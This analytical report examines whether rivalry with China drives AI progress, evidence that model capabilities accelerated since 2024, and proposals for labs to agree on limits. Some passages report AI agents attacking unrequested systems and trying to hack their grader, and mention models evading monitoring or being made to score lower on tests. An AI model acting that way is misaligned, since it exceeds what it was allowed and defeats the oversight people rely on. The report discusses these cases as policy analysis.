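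Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that China is competing mainly on efficient models, wide adoption, and AI in robots, cars and phones. Transformer adds that China's main AI plan doesn't mention AGI, and that the government hasn't pooled the country's computing power, which a serious state-led attempt to build AGI would require. On this view, American companies are racing mostly against each other to build AGI.

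But China may simply be adapting to its constraints. Brookings itself cites the shortage of chips and money as a cause of the Chinese approach. Nvidia and AMD asked to sell China 3.4 million chips, so they presumably expected buyers, and the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. With more compute, Chinese developers might compete much harder at the frontier.

CSIS also doubts that China is ahead on adoption. In a 2024 survey, 83% of Chinese organizations said they used generative AI, compared with 65% of American ones. But a 2025 McKinsey survey found almost no difference between the two countries. Later that year, Microsoft estimated that 15% of working-age people in China used AI, compared with 26% in the United States. China clearly leads in factory robots, with about 2 million in operation in 2024, while the United States had 390,000. None of this shows that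 adoption in China makes frontier models improve faster.

Transformer itself argues that companies promoted the race with China in order to win contracts and avoid regulation. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would help Chinese competitors. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the AI Action Plan, using it to support faster data center construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules. A political fund launched by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that the fund says would help China.

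A claim can be true even if companies profit from it, though, and Transformer accepts that some people who make this one are sincere. The companies also don't all want the same policies, since Anthropic has campaigned for the export controls that Nvidia opposes. The article makes a good case that the race was a useful argument in Washington, but it gives much less evidence that AI progressed faster as a result.

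### Cause or argument

Edelman thinks American officials mostly use the race to justify policies they already want, but that competition is a real political and economic motive in China. Several kinds of evidence could test this.

The simplest test is timing. If fear of China drives American investment, spending should jump after events that increase that fear. But training compute has grown steadily, by about fivefold a year since 2020, including after the first chip controls in 2022 and the alarm over DeepSeek in January 2025. This is evidence against a large effect, but it isn't decisive, because data on the newest models are thin and growth might have slowed without the rivalry.

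Company records, such as budget papers and board minutes, would be better evidence than public statements. They could show whether executives approved a data center because of China, because OpenAI or Google was building one, or because customers were waiting. A company that wants permits or contracts has a reason to mention China in public, whatever its real motive.

Researchers could study the effect of permits by comparing data centers that received faster federal approval with similar ones that didn't, and counting how many of each opened and when. The comparison could also show whether officials gave faster approval to projects that companies would have finished on time without it.

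The strongest evidence that rivalry caused a change comes from the chip trade. China planned to build its own chip industry long before 2022, but American controls forced Chinese buyers to replace products they could no longer get. There is far less evidence that rivalry has affected American companies' spending, which matters most at the frontier. Transformer recounts that in 2017 Sam Altman, a founder of OpenAI, told American intelligence officials that China had started a huge AGI project and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch, and OpenAI later got $13 billion from Microsoft.

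## Has AI progress accelerated since 2024, and why?

Training compute grew at a fairly steady rate throughout the years of rivalry with China, but models have improved faster since 2024. The date and size of the speed-up vary across the main measures of progress. These differences help identify the cause, because each proposed explanation implies when progress should have sped up and at which companies.

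### A faster trend since the first reasoning models

The frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about 6 points a year before reasoning models appeared in 2024, and it has risen about 14 points a year since. The 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would take more than three years to cover at the old rate and 17 months at the new one.

When Epoch AI compared its eight candidate curves in April 2026, a single straight line did worse than the alternatives on three of the four measures: the index itself, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, and a combined score for several mathematics benchmarks. The best fit overall was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch AI got the same result when it corrected for the growing number of releases, which can make progress look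 faster than it is. But several curves that keep getting steeper also predicted the data well, so the comparison doesn't show whether progress sped up once or is still speeding up.

The exception was WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which a model writes machine-learning code in at most five attempts and without outside tools. A single straight line fitted its results best. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed reinforcement learning at tasks with such restrictions. The benchmark also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could easily have gone undetected. The three measures on which progress did accelerate consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply.

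Growth in METR's time horizons sped up at about the same time. METR had suspected this in its original 2025 analysis but had only six models to support it. By early 2026 it had enough to confirm the speed-up, and *METR Time Horizons* put the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months instead of seven, or growth of roughly 10× a year instead of 3.3×. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put it at 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Time horizons therefore grew very fast throughout 2026, but the two estimates don't show growth speeding up again during the year.

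A single model's result is a poor guide to the trend. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, forecast that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Cotra considered this much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026), because METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours and that of the previous record-holder, released ten weeks earlier, at five. But METR had so few long tasks that its 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks, and the 27-hour horizon it measured in November is close to Cotra's original forecast.

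Part of the apparent speed-up in 2024 may come from the tasks used to measure it. Between GPT-4 and early 2025, the best models' time horizons rose through the range from 2 to 30 minutes, where Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. But horizons kept doubling quickly after they passed an hour, where longer tasks do get harder, so this can't explain the later growth. Errors in the human timings can't explain it either. Counting the testers' failed attempts would lengthen the horizons by 28% to 47%, but ErnestScribbler found that it hardly changes the doubling time.

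Progress on work that depends on judgement is harder to assess. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, who found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, but the tests are too new to show whether that improvement has sped up.

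### A sharp fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

In OpenAI's own data, the change comes more than a year later. In November 2026, Pachocki published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on unseen code from the company's software. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls by about 0.12 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. Other ways of fitting the trend give a ratio between 4 and 10, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

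The ratio is so high partly because the earlier rate was so low. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which OpenAI had released nearly three years earlier. Loss began to fall steadily again with GPT-5.3. If loss had fallen twice as fast in the earlier period, which would still have been slow, the ratio would be 3.5.

OpenAI acknowledges that it measured loss on a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a product of how the loss was measured. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could have distorted the flat part of the curve but happened too early to explain a break in 2026. Ord also objected that newer models train on more code, so a test on code would exaggerate their progress. Ivanov checked this with 19 open-weight models and found that their losses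 on code, web pages and other text were closely related. OpenAI's models may differ, but his result makes it less likely that testing on code produced the break.

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, although the change is less clear than in OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies used different test text, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

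METR found no speed-up in early 2026 in the Epoch Capabilities Index or in its own equivalent, the METR Capability Index, even though models appear to have become much better at predicting text. In a note on 5 December, three METR researchers suggested that this is because models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for example by reasoning for longer before they answer. Models can use as many tokens as they need in the tests behind both indexes, so a model that reasons well can score highly even if its pretraining loss has barely improved. On this view, OpenAI's gains before 2026 came mostly from better reasoning, and more of its recent gains have come from pretraining. Total progress could then continue at the same rate while loss fell much faster.

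METR presents this as a hypothesis, and its notes go through less review than its reports. But other evidence supports the first half of the explanation. Kaplan reports that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved Anthropic's models on benchmarks but barely changed their loss. In Ivanov's sample, ECI scores at a fixed loss rose about half as fast as the open-weight frontier, so roughly half of that frontier's progress came from something other than lower loss.

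### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's study of Anthropic, which occupied the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Anthropic could refuse requests for information and remove anything non-public from the published report.

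METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which let it include models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) combines this with other evidence and concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate is higher than some specialists had predicted. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI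 safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Anthropic's public models alone could instead reflect a one-time jump when the company introduced Mythos, its largest class of model, and otherwise steady progress. Mowshowitz argues that the unreleased models rule this out, and notes that including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before also fits the data well. Under that reading, the jump accounts for some of the 1.9, but progress has still sped up.

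The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this may be because the scores of Anthropic's older models are too low, which would exaggerate the company's later speed-up, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The choice of dates could account for part of the 1.4, because the earlier period begins before the first reasoning models. If the industry's frontier had risen 6 points a year until September 2024 and 14 points a year since then, METR's comparison would find a speed-up of about 1.2, even though nothing had changed in October 2025.

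METR is much less certain about what caused the acceleration than about its measurement of it. It guesses that AI assistance with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR had no decisive evidence for this, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. Some employees gave figures as high as 12 times in informal polls, but METR largely discounted these because people had answered without much thought. It found that AI had not yet carried out major model-training projects on its own. It also concluded that other factors had probably helped in late 2025, and that training compute had not grown fast enough to explain the speed-up.

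Readers can't check most of this reasoning. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help competitors move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. The full report might therefore make the 80% guess easier to judge without proving it right.

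Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up its progress have risen during the year. In April it described the effect as well short of a doubling. In August it told the public that AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the August report was just below 2, and the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

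### Reinforcement learning reached developers at different times

The next table lists the main changes. The rates for Anthropic come from METR's ratio and from dprkay's figure of 29 points a year for the recent trend.

| Measure | Earlier pace | Recent pace | When it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, all developers | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | 2024 |
| METR time horizon, all developers | doubling every 7 months | doubling every 3.6 months | around 2024 |
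| AECI, Anthropic | about 15 points a year | about 29 points a year | October 2025 |
| Pretraining loss, OpenAI | falling 0.022 a year | falling 0.156 a year | February 2026 |

The usual explanation for the changes of 2024 is large-scale reinforcement learning, which arrived with OpenAI's first reasoning models. But developers also began letting models use more computing to answer each question at the same time, and Epoch AI could not separate the two effects. AI assistance can't explain the changes, because AI agents weren't yet good enough to do much research.

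The blogger nostalgebraist extends this explanation to Anthropic in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a collection of comments begun in 2024. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and because they led the field at the time, the industry's frontier sped up too. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled, which let Anthropic catch up. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration across the industry, the frontier should now be moving at about four times its original pace. Instead, each company seems to have sped up once. Anthropic's speed-up perhaps came later because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later.

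This account fits the steady rise of the industry's frontier from late 2024 to June 2026. It also explains why METR found a smaller speed-up when it included every developer. It predicts that Anthropic's progress will now continue at a constant rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024.

The dates fit nostalgebraist's explanation less well. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, eight months before its scores began to rise faster, so for the explanation to hold, Anthropic must have substantially expanded its reinforcement learning later that year. METR saw Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI assistance. That counts against the explanation, but the redactions make it impossible to tell how strongly.

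Scaling up reinforcement learning can speed up progress only for a limited time. A developer that spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning can increase that amount 50-fold by raising the share to 50%, but only once. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total compute. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* used this argument to suggest that the speedup might soon end, leaving time horizons less than a year ahead of their old trend. *METR Time Horizons* also predicted a return to slower growth.

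The slowdown hasn't come yet. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, each year brings almost two years of progress at the old rate of one doubling every seven months. Since OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, horizons have moved about two years ahead of the old trend. If reinforcement learning is still the main cause, developers must also have found better ways to use it, or ways to train models to make better use of long answers.

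### OpenAI's stalled pretraining

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) thinks METR should have considered a simpler possible cause for the break in OpenAI's loss. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026, close to the break, it released a new pretrained model, which its president, Greg Brockman, called the result of two years of research. By then the company had far more chips than its earlier pretraining runs had used. Once it had fixed its problems, it could apply two years of improvements together and then enlarge its runs quickly.

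If this explanation is right, OpenAI's loss should fall steeply while it uses up the backlog, then more slowly. Companies whose pretraining never stalled should show a much smaller break. Anthropic's curve fits that prediction fairly well, because its loss kept falling before 2026 and its break is less clear. But a recovery at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster this year, so something else may have helped both companies.

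Catching up after slow progress can look like a lasting acceleration because both produce a steep line. If OpenAI had improved its pretraining steadily since 2023, it might have reached the same loss in late 2026 without a break in the trend. The published figures cover only nine months after the break, which is too short to show whether loss will keep falling this fast.

### More compute

Developers have had more money to spend. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies other than Google grew 3.2× in 2024, 4.7× in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8× in early 2026. Higher revenue pays for more chips, but compute would have to grow extraordinarily fast to double the pace of progress by itself.

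In the earlier example, training compute grows 5× a year and methods improve 3×, so effective compute grows 15×. Doubling that pace on a logarithmic scale means squaring the growth factor, to 225× a year. If methods still improved 3×, training compute would have to grow 75× a year. Anthropic's compute is probably growing only about 6× a year.

Mythos belongs to a larger class than Anthropic's previous models, so a bigger training run probably explains some of its lead. But Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled while the growth rate of its training compute did not. This is evidence against the strictest view of compute limits, that better ideas and more labour barely speed up research unless compute also grows faster. It doesn't rule out compute becoming a limit once progress is several times faster than today.

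### AI doing AI research

AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and not their value.

Kwa (2026) used economic models to estimate how much faster research might go as a result. The simplest version assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. A researcher's total output then rises with the square root of the amount of code, so eight times as much code means 2.8 times as much output. Research also needs compute for experiments. Kwa cites a formula from Greenblatt:

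pace of research = (researcher output)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

If compute stays the same, 2.8 times the output raises the pace to 1.8 times what it was. The table below applies both steps to the quarterly figures that Kwa cites. The last column adjusts for AI writing longer code to do the same job, using Kwa's rough estimate that it writes 1.83 times as many lines.

| Quarter | Code per person (2021–2024 = 1) | Researcher output | Pace of research | Pace after allowing for longer code |
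|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Early 2026 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Spring 2026 | 8.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

On these assumptions, AI assistance could account for progress being 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast by spring 2026. METR's guess implies a similar figure of about 1.7, because it attributes 80% of the extra speed in its estimate of 1.9 to AI assistance. But assistance would have sped up research by only 10% to 30% in late 2025, when Anthropic's scores began to rise faster, and the models released then came from even earlier work. AI assistance therefore explains the rising speed during 2026 much better than the initial acceleration in October 2025, which supports METR's view that something else contributed at first.

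These estimates could be too high. AI makes it easy to write code that nobody would have bothered with before, and researchers may spend more time coding because they enjoy it. In a METR experiment in early 2025, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Today's models are much better, but people can still misjudge the benefit. The estimates could also be too low, because Kwa's simple version leaves out any help with reading, planning or analysis. Kwa thinks AI has probably more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

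In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment in its organisation.

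Having AI write most of a company's code is therefore not enough to speed up progress on its models, at least with the level of help Google's researchers were getting. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building new models a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). Both statements could be true if AI assistance increased only recently, or if it offset growing difficulties that would otherwise have slowed progress. Company leaders also have reasons to promote their products, and the interview mostly gave an opinion, while the October report gave figures.

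A combination of causes fits the evidence better than any single one. Reinforcement learning best explains the speed-up in 2024 and probably part of Anthropic's in late 2025. OpenAI's recovery from stalled pretraining explains much of the break in its loss. AI assistance probably became important at Anthropic during 2026, though METR's figure of 80% is hard to trust without seeing the hidden evidence. If assistance is now the main cause, progress should keep speeding up as the models improve, and other developers should follow. If Anthropic sped up mainly because it was late to adopt reinforcement learning, its progress should settle at the new rate.

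### How much cheaper training and rivalry can explain

Cheaper chips could have caused the acceleration only by making compute grow faster. Chips bought in 2025 offered almost twice the performance per dollar of those bought in 2024, but METR found that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's speed-up. Better methods explain some of the acceleration. A discovery such as large-scale reinforcement learning advances the frontier and also makes a given level of ability cheaper to reach, so in this case the falling cost of training results from the discovery and did not cause the acceleration.

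Falling costs may have had a larger indirect effect. In reinforcement learning, a model produces enormous numbers of attempts, and AI agents that help with research also use a great many tokens. Roodman and Bye found that the price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen about 13× a year, probably since 2021. At that rate, work that cost $1 million would cost less than $500 three years later. A steady fall in price could therefore have caused a sudden acceleration once these methods became affordable. Nobody has measured how much this mattered, and researchers also had to discover the methods.

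National rivalry explains even less. OpenAI released its first reasoning model four months before DeepSeek's R1 caused alarm in Washington. Even if rivalry with China had grown over five years to account for half of developers' training spending, it would have made progress only about 5% faster over that period. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress became 90% faster. DeepSeek published its method for training R1 in January 2025, which may have helped other developers adopt reinforcement learning. But there is no public evidence that Anthropic depended on it, and a Chinese company publishing its research is different from governments spending more to win a race.

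Competition between American companies fits the order of events better. OpenAI sped up first, and Anthropic caught up about a year later, possibly by using similar methods. Anthropic expects its competitors to learn from its work too, since it withheld most of METR's best evidence to avoid helping them.

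## Could rivals agree to slow down?

In late 2026, senior figures at Anthropic and OpenAI said they wanted the industry to slow down together. Forecasts that extend the trends of 2026 assume instead that the leading developers will keep going as fast as they can. A joint slowdown could affect the pace of progress more than national rivalry does. A six-month pause by the leading developers would set progress back six months, while a generous estimate is that rivalry with China speeds it up by three.

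### What the companies proposed

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the first proposal in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it had begun to help build its successors. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

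Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, without stopping training altogether, and he wants outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. He thinks the pause that some people called for in 2023 made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He argues that an extra year or two of safety research now could greatly reduce the risk.

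The plan starts with evaluators who work inside each company with the same kind of access as employees, as supervisors do at some banks. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds that the law should include a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

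In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on "common limits", based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In December he told MIT Technology Review that "we must establish a stopping point", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

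The companies could set the first limit at a loss of 0.70 on OpenAI's test text. overfeed.news reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and that OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Developers can use small training runs to predict the loss of a large one, so the companies could plan each run to finish just above 0.70 until their monitoring met the agreed standard. At OpenAI's 2026 rate of progress, the limit would take effect less than five months after a model reached 0.76.

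OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in a 30 November essay that the company had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The Rupture Brief points out that the essay names no outsider who could verify such claims.

### Objections to a limit on loss

*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed Pachocki's idea but argued that loss alone would be a poor basis for a limit. Loss can rank models in the wrong order because it doesn't capture what they learn from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's internal index of ability, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

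Developers could also cheat. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. Because it gives zero probability to every token containing a Z, its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily notice that trick, but it would be harder to decide whether a company was cheating if it changed how it splits text into tokens or trained its model to predict several tokens at once. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to reveal abilities the company had hidden.

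Kaplan worries most that companies would respond by doing more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. A model learns whatever earns it a reward, so a badly designed task can teach it bad behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of training tasks and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

A limit would also give companies time to find better training methods, as Lorica notes. Suppose it lasts a year, during which methods improve 3× and the compute available for a training run grows 5×. The first run after the limit ends could then have 15 times the effective compute of the last run before it, which would put the frontier back where it would have been without the limit.

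Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, call this build-up an overhang. It would also let anyone who broke the agreement, or stole the unused methods, advance very quickly. They still support a limit on loss if a reasonable third party enforces it, because it would gain time and the companies could relax it gradually. They would prefer to restrict work on better training methods as well.

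Pachocki acknowledges several of the problems, including that the losses of different companies' models are hard to compare. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve this fairly easily by testing every company's models on the same text. Besides loss, Kaplan would track the overall ability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

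### Why a limit on compute gets weaker

A limit on training compute looks simpler than a limit on capability, because it is easier to count the operations in a training run than to measure what a model can do. But better methods get more out of each operation, so a fixed limit permits a more capable model every year. The next table assumes an agreement that caps every training run at 10^26 operations. It shows the effective compute of the largest permitted run, compared with a run of that size today.

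| Yearly gain from methods | After one year | After two years | After three years | Cap needed in year three to allow no increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× (small models of fixed size) | 1.6× | 2.6× | 4.1× | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| 3× (pretraining, 2012–2023) | 3× | 9× | 27× | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 10× (Ho's 2026 best guess) | 10× | 100× | 1,000× | 10^23 |

A fixed cap would still slow progress considerably. If methods improve 3× a year, effective compute would grow 3× a year instead of 15×, or about 40% as fast on a logarithmic scale. The yearly gain could be closer to 1.6×, because the benefits of some methods increase only when training runs get bigger.

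To stop progress in effective compute, regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, and nobody knows how quickly. If they cut it by a factor of three each year but methods improved 10× a year, the largest permitted run would have 37 times as much effective compute after three years. A lower cap would also apply to many more developers. In the earlier example with cheaper chips, a result that costs $100 million today would cost just over $1 million after three years, which small companies can afford.

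A cap of 10^26 operations might already be too high to matter much. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less compute than that to train, often far less. Some of these models advanced the frontier.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) made a related criticism of the laws that governments were then preparing, which largely assumed that better models would come from more pretraining, while companies were turning to methods such as longer reasoning. The paper also suggested that pretraining might be reaching its limits, which now looks wrong given how quickly OpenAI's pretraining loss fell in 2026. But reasoning models did improve greatly without much more pretraining.

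A limit on loss doesn't weaken as training methods improve. A developer with a better method reaches the limit using less compute, but still has to stop there. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase thinks loss is a much better basis for a limit than compute. However, the developer can use the compute it saves for reinforcement learning. In Ivanov's sample, roughly half of the progress of open-weight models came from something other than lower loss. If the same were true of frontier models, a limit on loss would roughly halve the pace of progress.

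That estimate could be too high or too low. Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning if it were the only way forward, but there may be a limit to how much it can improve a given pretrained model. Larsen and colleagues think further training may be enough to turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build better systems despite the limit.

A limit on tested ability would cover every kind of training. But a company can measure a finished model's ability only after training it, and could deliberately make the model score lower on the tests. The limit would also have to cover unreleased models. Anthropic's published charts include three of these, from August, September and November 2026, and the November one scores well above the best model the company sells. If the limit covered only released models, Anthropic could keep using stronger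 ones for its research.

### What governments have agreed

Governments have so far made commitments to oversee AI, but none that directly limit its pace. On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The accord contains voluntary promises on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sees it as encouraging the companies to press ahead and police themselves. Altman has suggested that the companies could discuss limits on loss as part of the accord's work on common standards, but the accord doesn't require such limits.

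The United States and China agreed in September to hold talks about AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could stop an accident from turning into a crisis, but it doesn't restrict what either country builds.

Trump and President Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed they needed some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI under human control. The US Treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement from the talks included that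 agreement.

Britain wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. None of these sets a maximum speed for AI progress. But the prime minister, Andy Burnham, also warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. If the compact required people to approve each step of AI-run research, it would indirectly slow that research.

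### Whether an agreement would hold

Any company or country that slows down risks being overtaken by one that doesn't. Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average, or roughly 8 points on Epoch AI's index. If American developers halved their pace and Chinese developers kept theirs, China would catch up in about 14 months. It would probably take longer, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have fewer new ones to imitate.

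Amodei's answer to the danger from China shows how hard a global agreement would be. He thinks a complete stop is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei believes the United States has enough of a lead to take precautions. Amodei also supports three bills that would help restrain China, but those bills could make Beijing suspect that a joint slowdown was another way to hold it back.

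American companies have reasons to distrust each other too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. A limit on how fast models may improve would tend to protect Anthropic's lead, whereas a common ceiling on capability would let competitors catch up while Anthropic waited. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, still responded favourably to Amodei's proposal.

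Competition law is another obstacle, since it restricts agreements between rival companies. *Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal, describes four ways to make developers pause when a model turns out to be dangerous. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree in advance to pause, accept a shared auditor's decision, or be required to pause by law. The proposal treats competition law as a major difficulty, and Amodei also says some kinds of coordination will need government support.

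A slowdown among the leaders is still more feasible than these problems suggest, because only a few companies, mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, would have to take part. Some of the people in charge also seem worried. *An Alien Mind, Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, a summary of another essay by Pachocki on the forum LessWrong, reports that he thinks nobody knows how to build self-improving AI safely and that the tools for monitoring it are starting to fail.

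Checking compliance is the hardest part of an agreement between countries. The 1972 arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers, which satellites could count. Satellites can also find gigawatt data centers, so each government could estimate how much computing the other had. But satellites can't show what a company is training in a data center or how efficient its methods are. A limit on compute also becomes less effective as those methods improve. A limit on a model's loss or ability would stay effective longer, but someone would have to test the models from inside the company.

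Anthropic has begun to let outside evaluators do this kind of work, although it could refuse METR's requests for information. A limit covering both countries would require Washington and Beijing to give inspectors at least that much access to their most valuable technology. A temporary slowdown by a few American companies would require much less trust, but it could probably last only months because their Chinese competitors are close behind.

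## What do forecasts that combine these forces predict?

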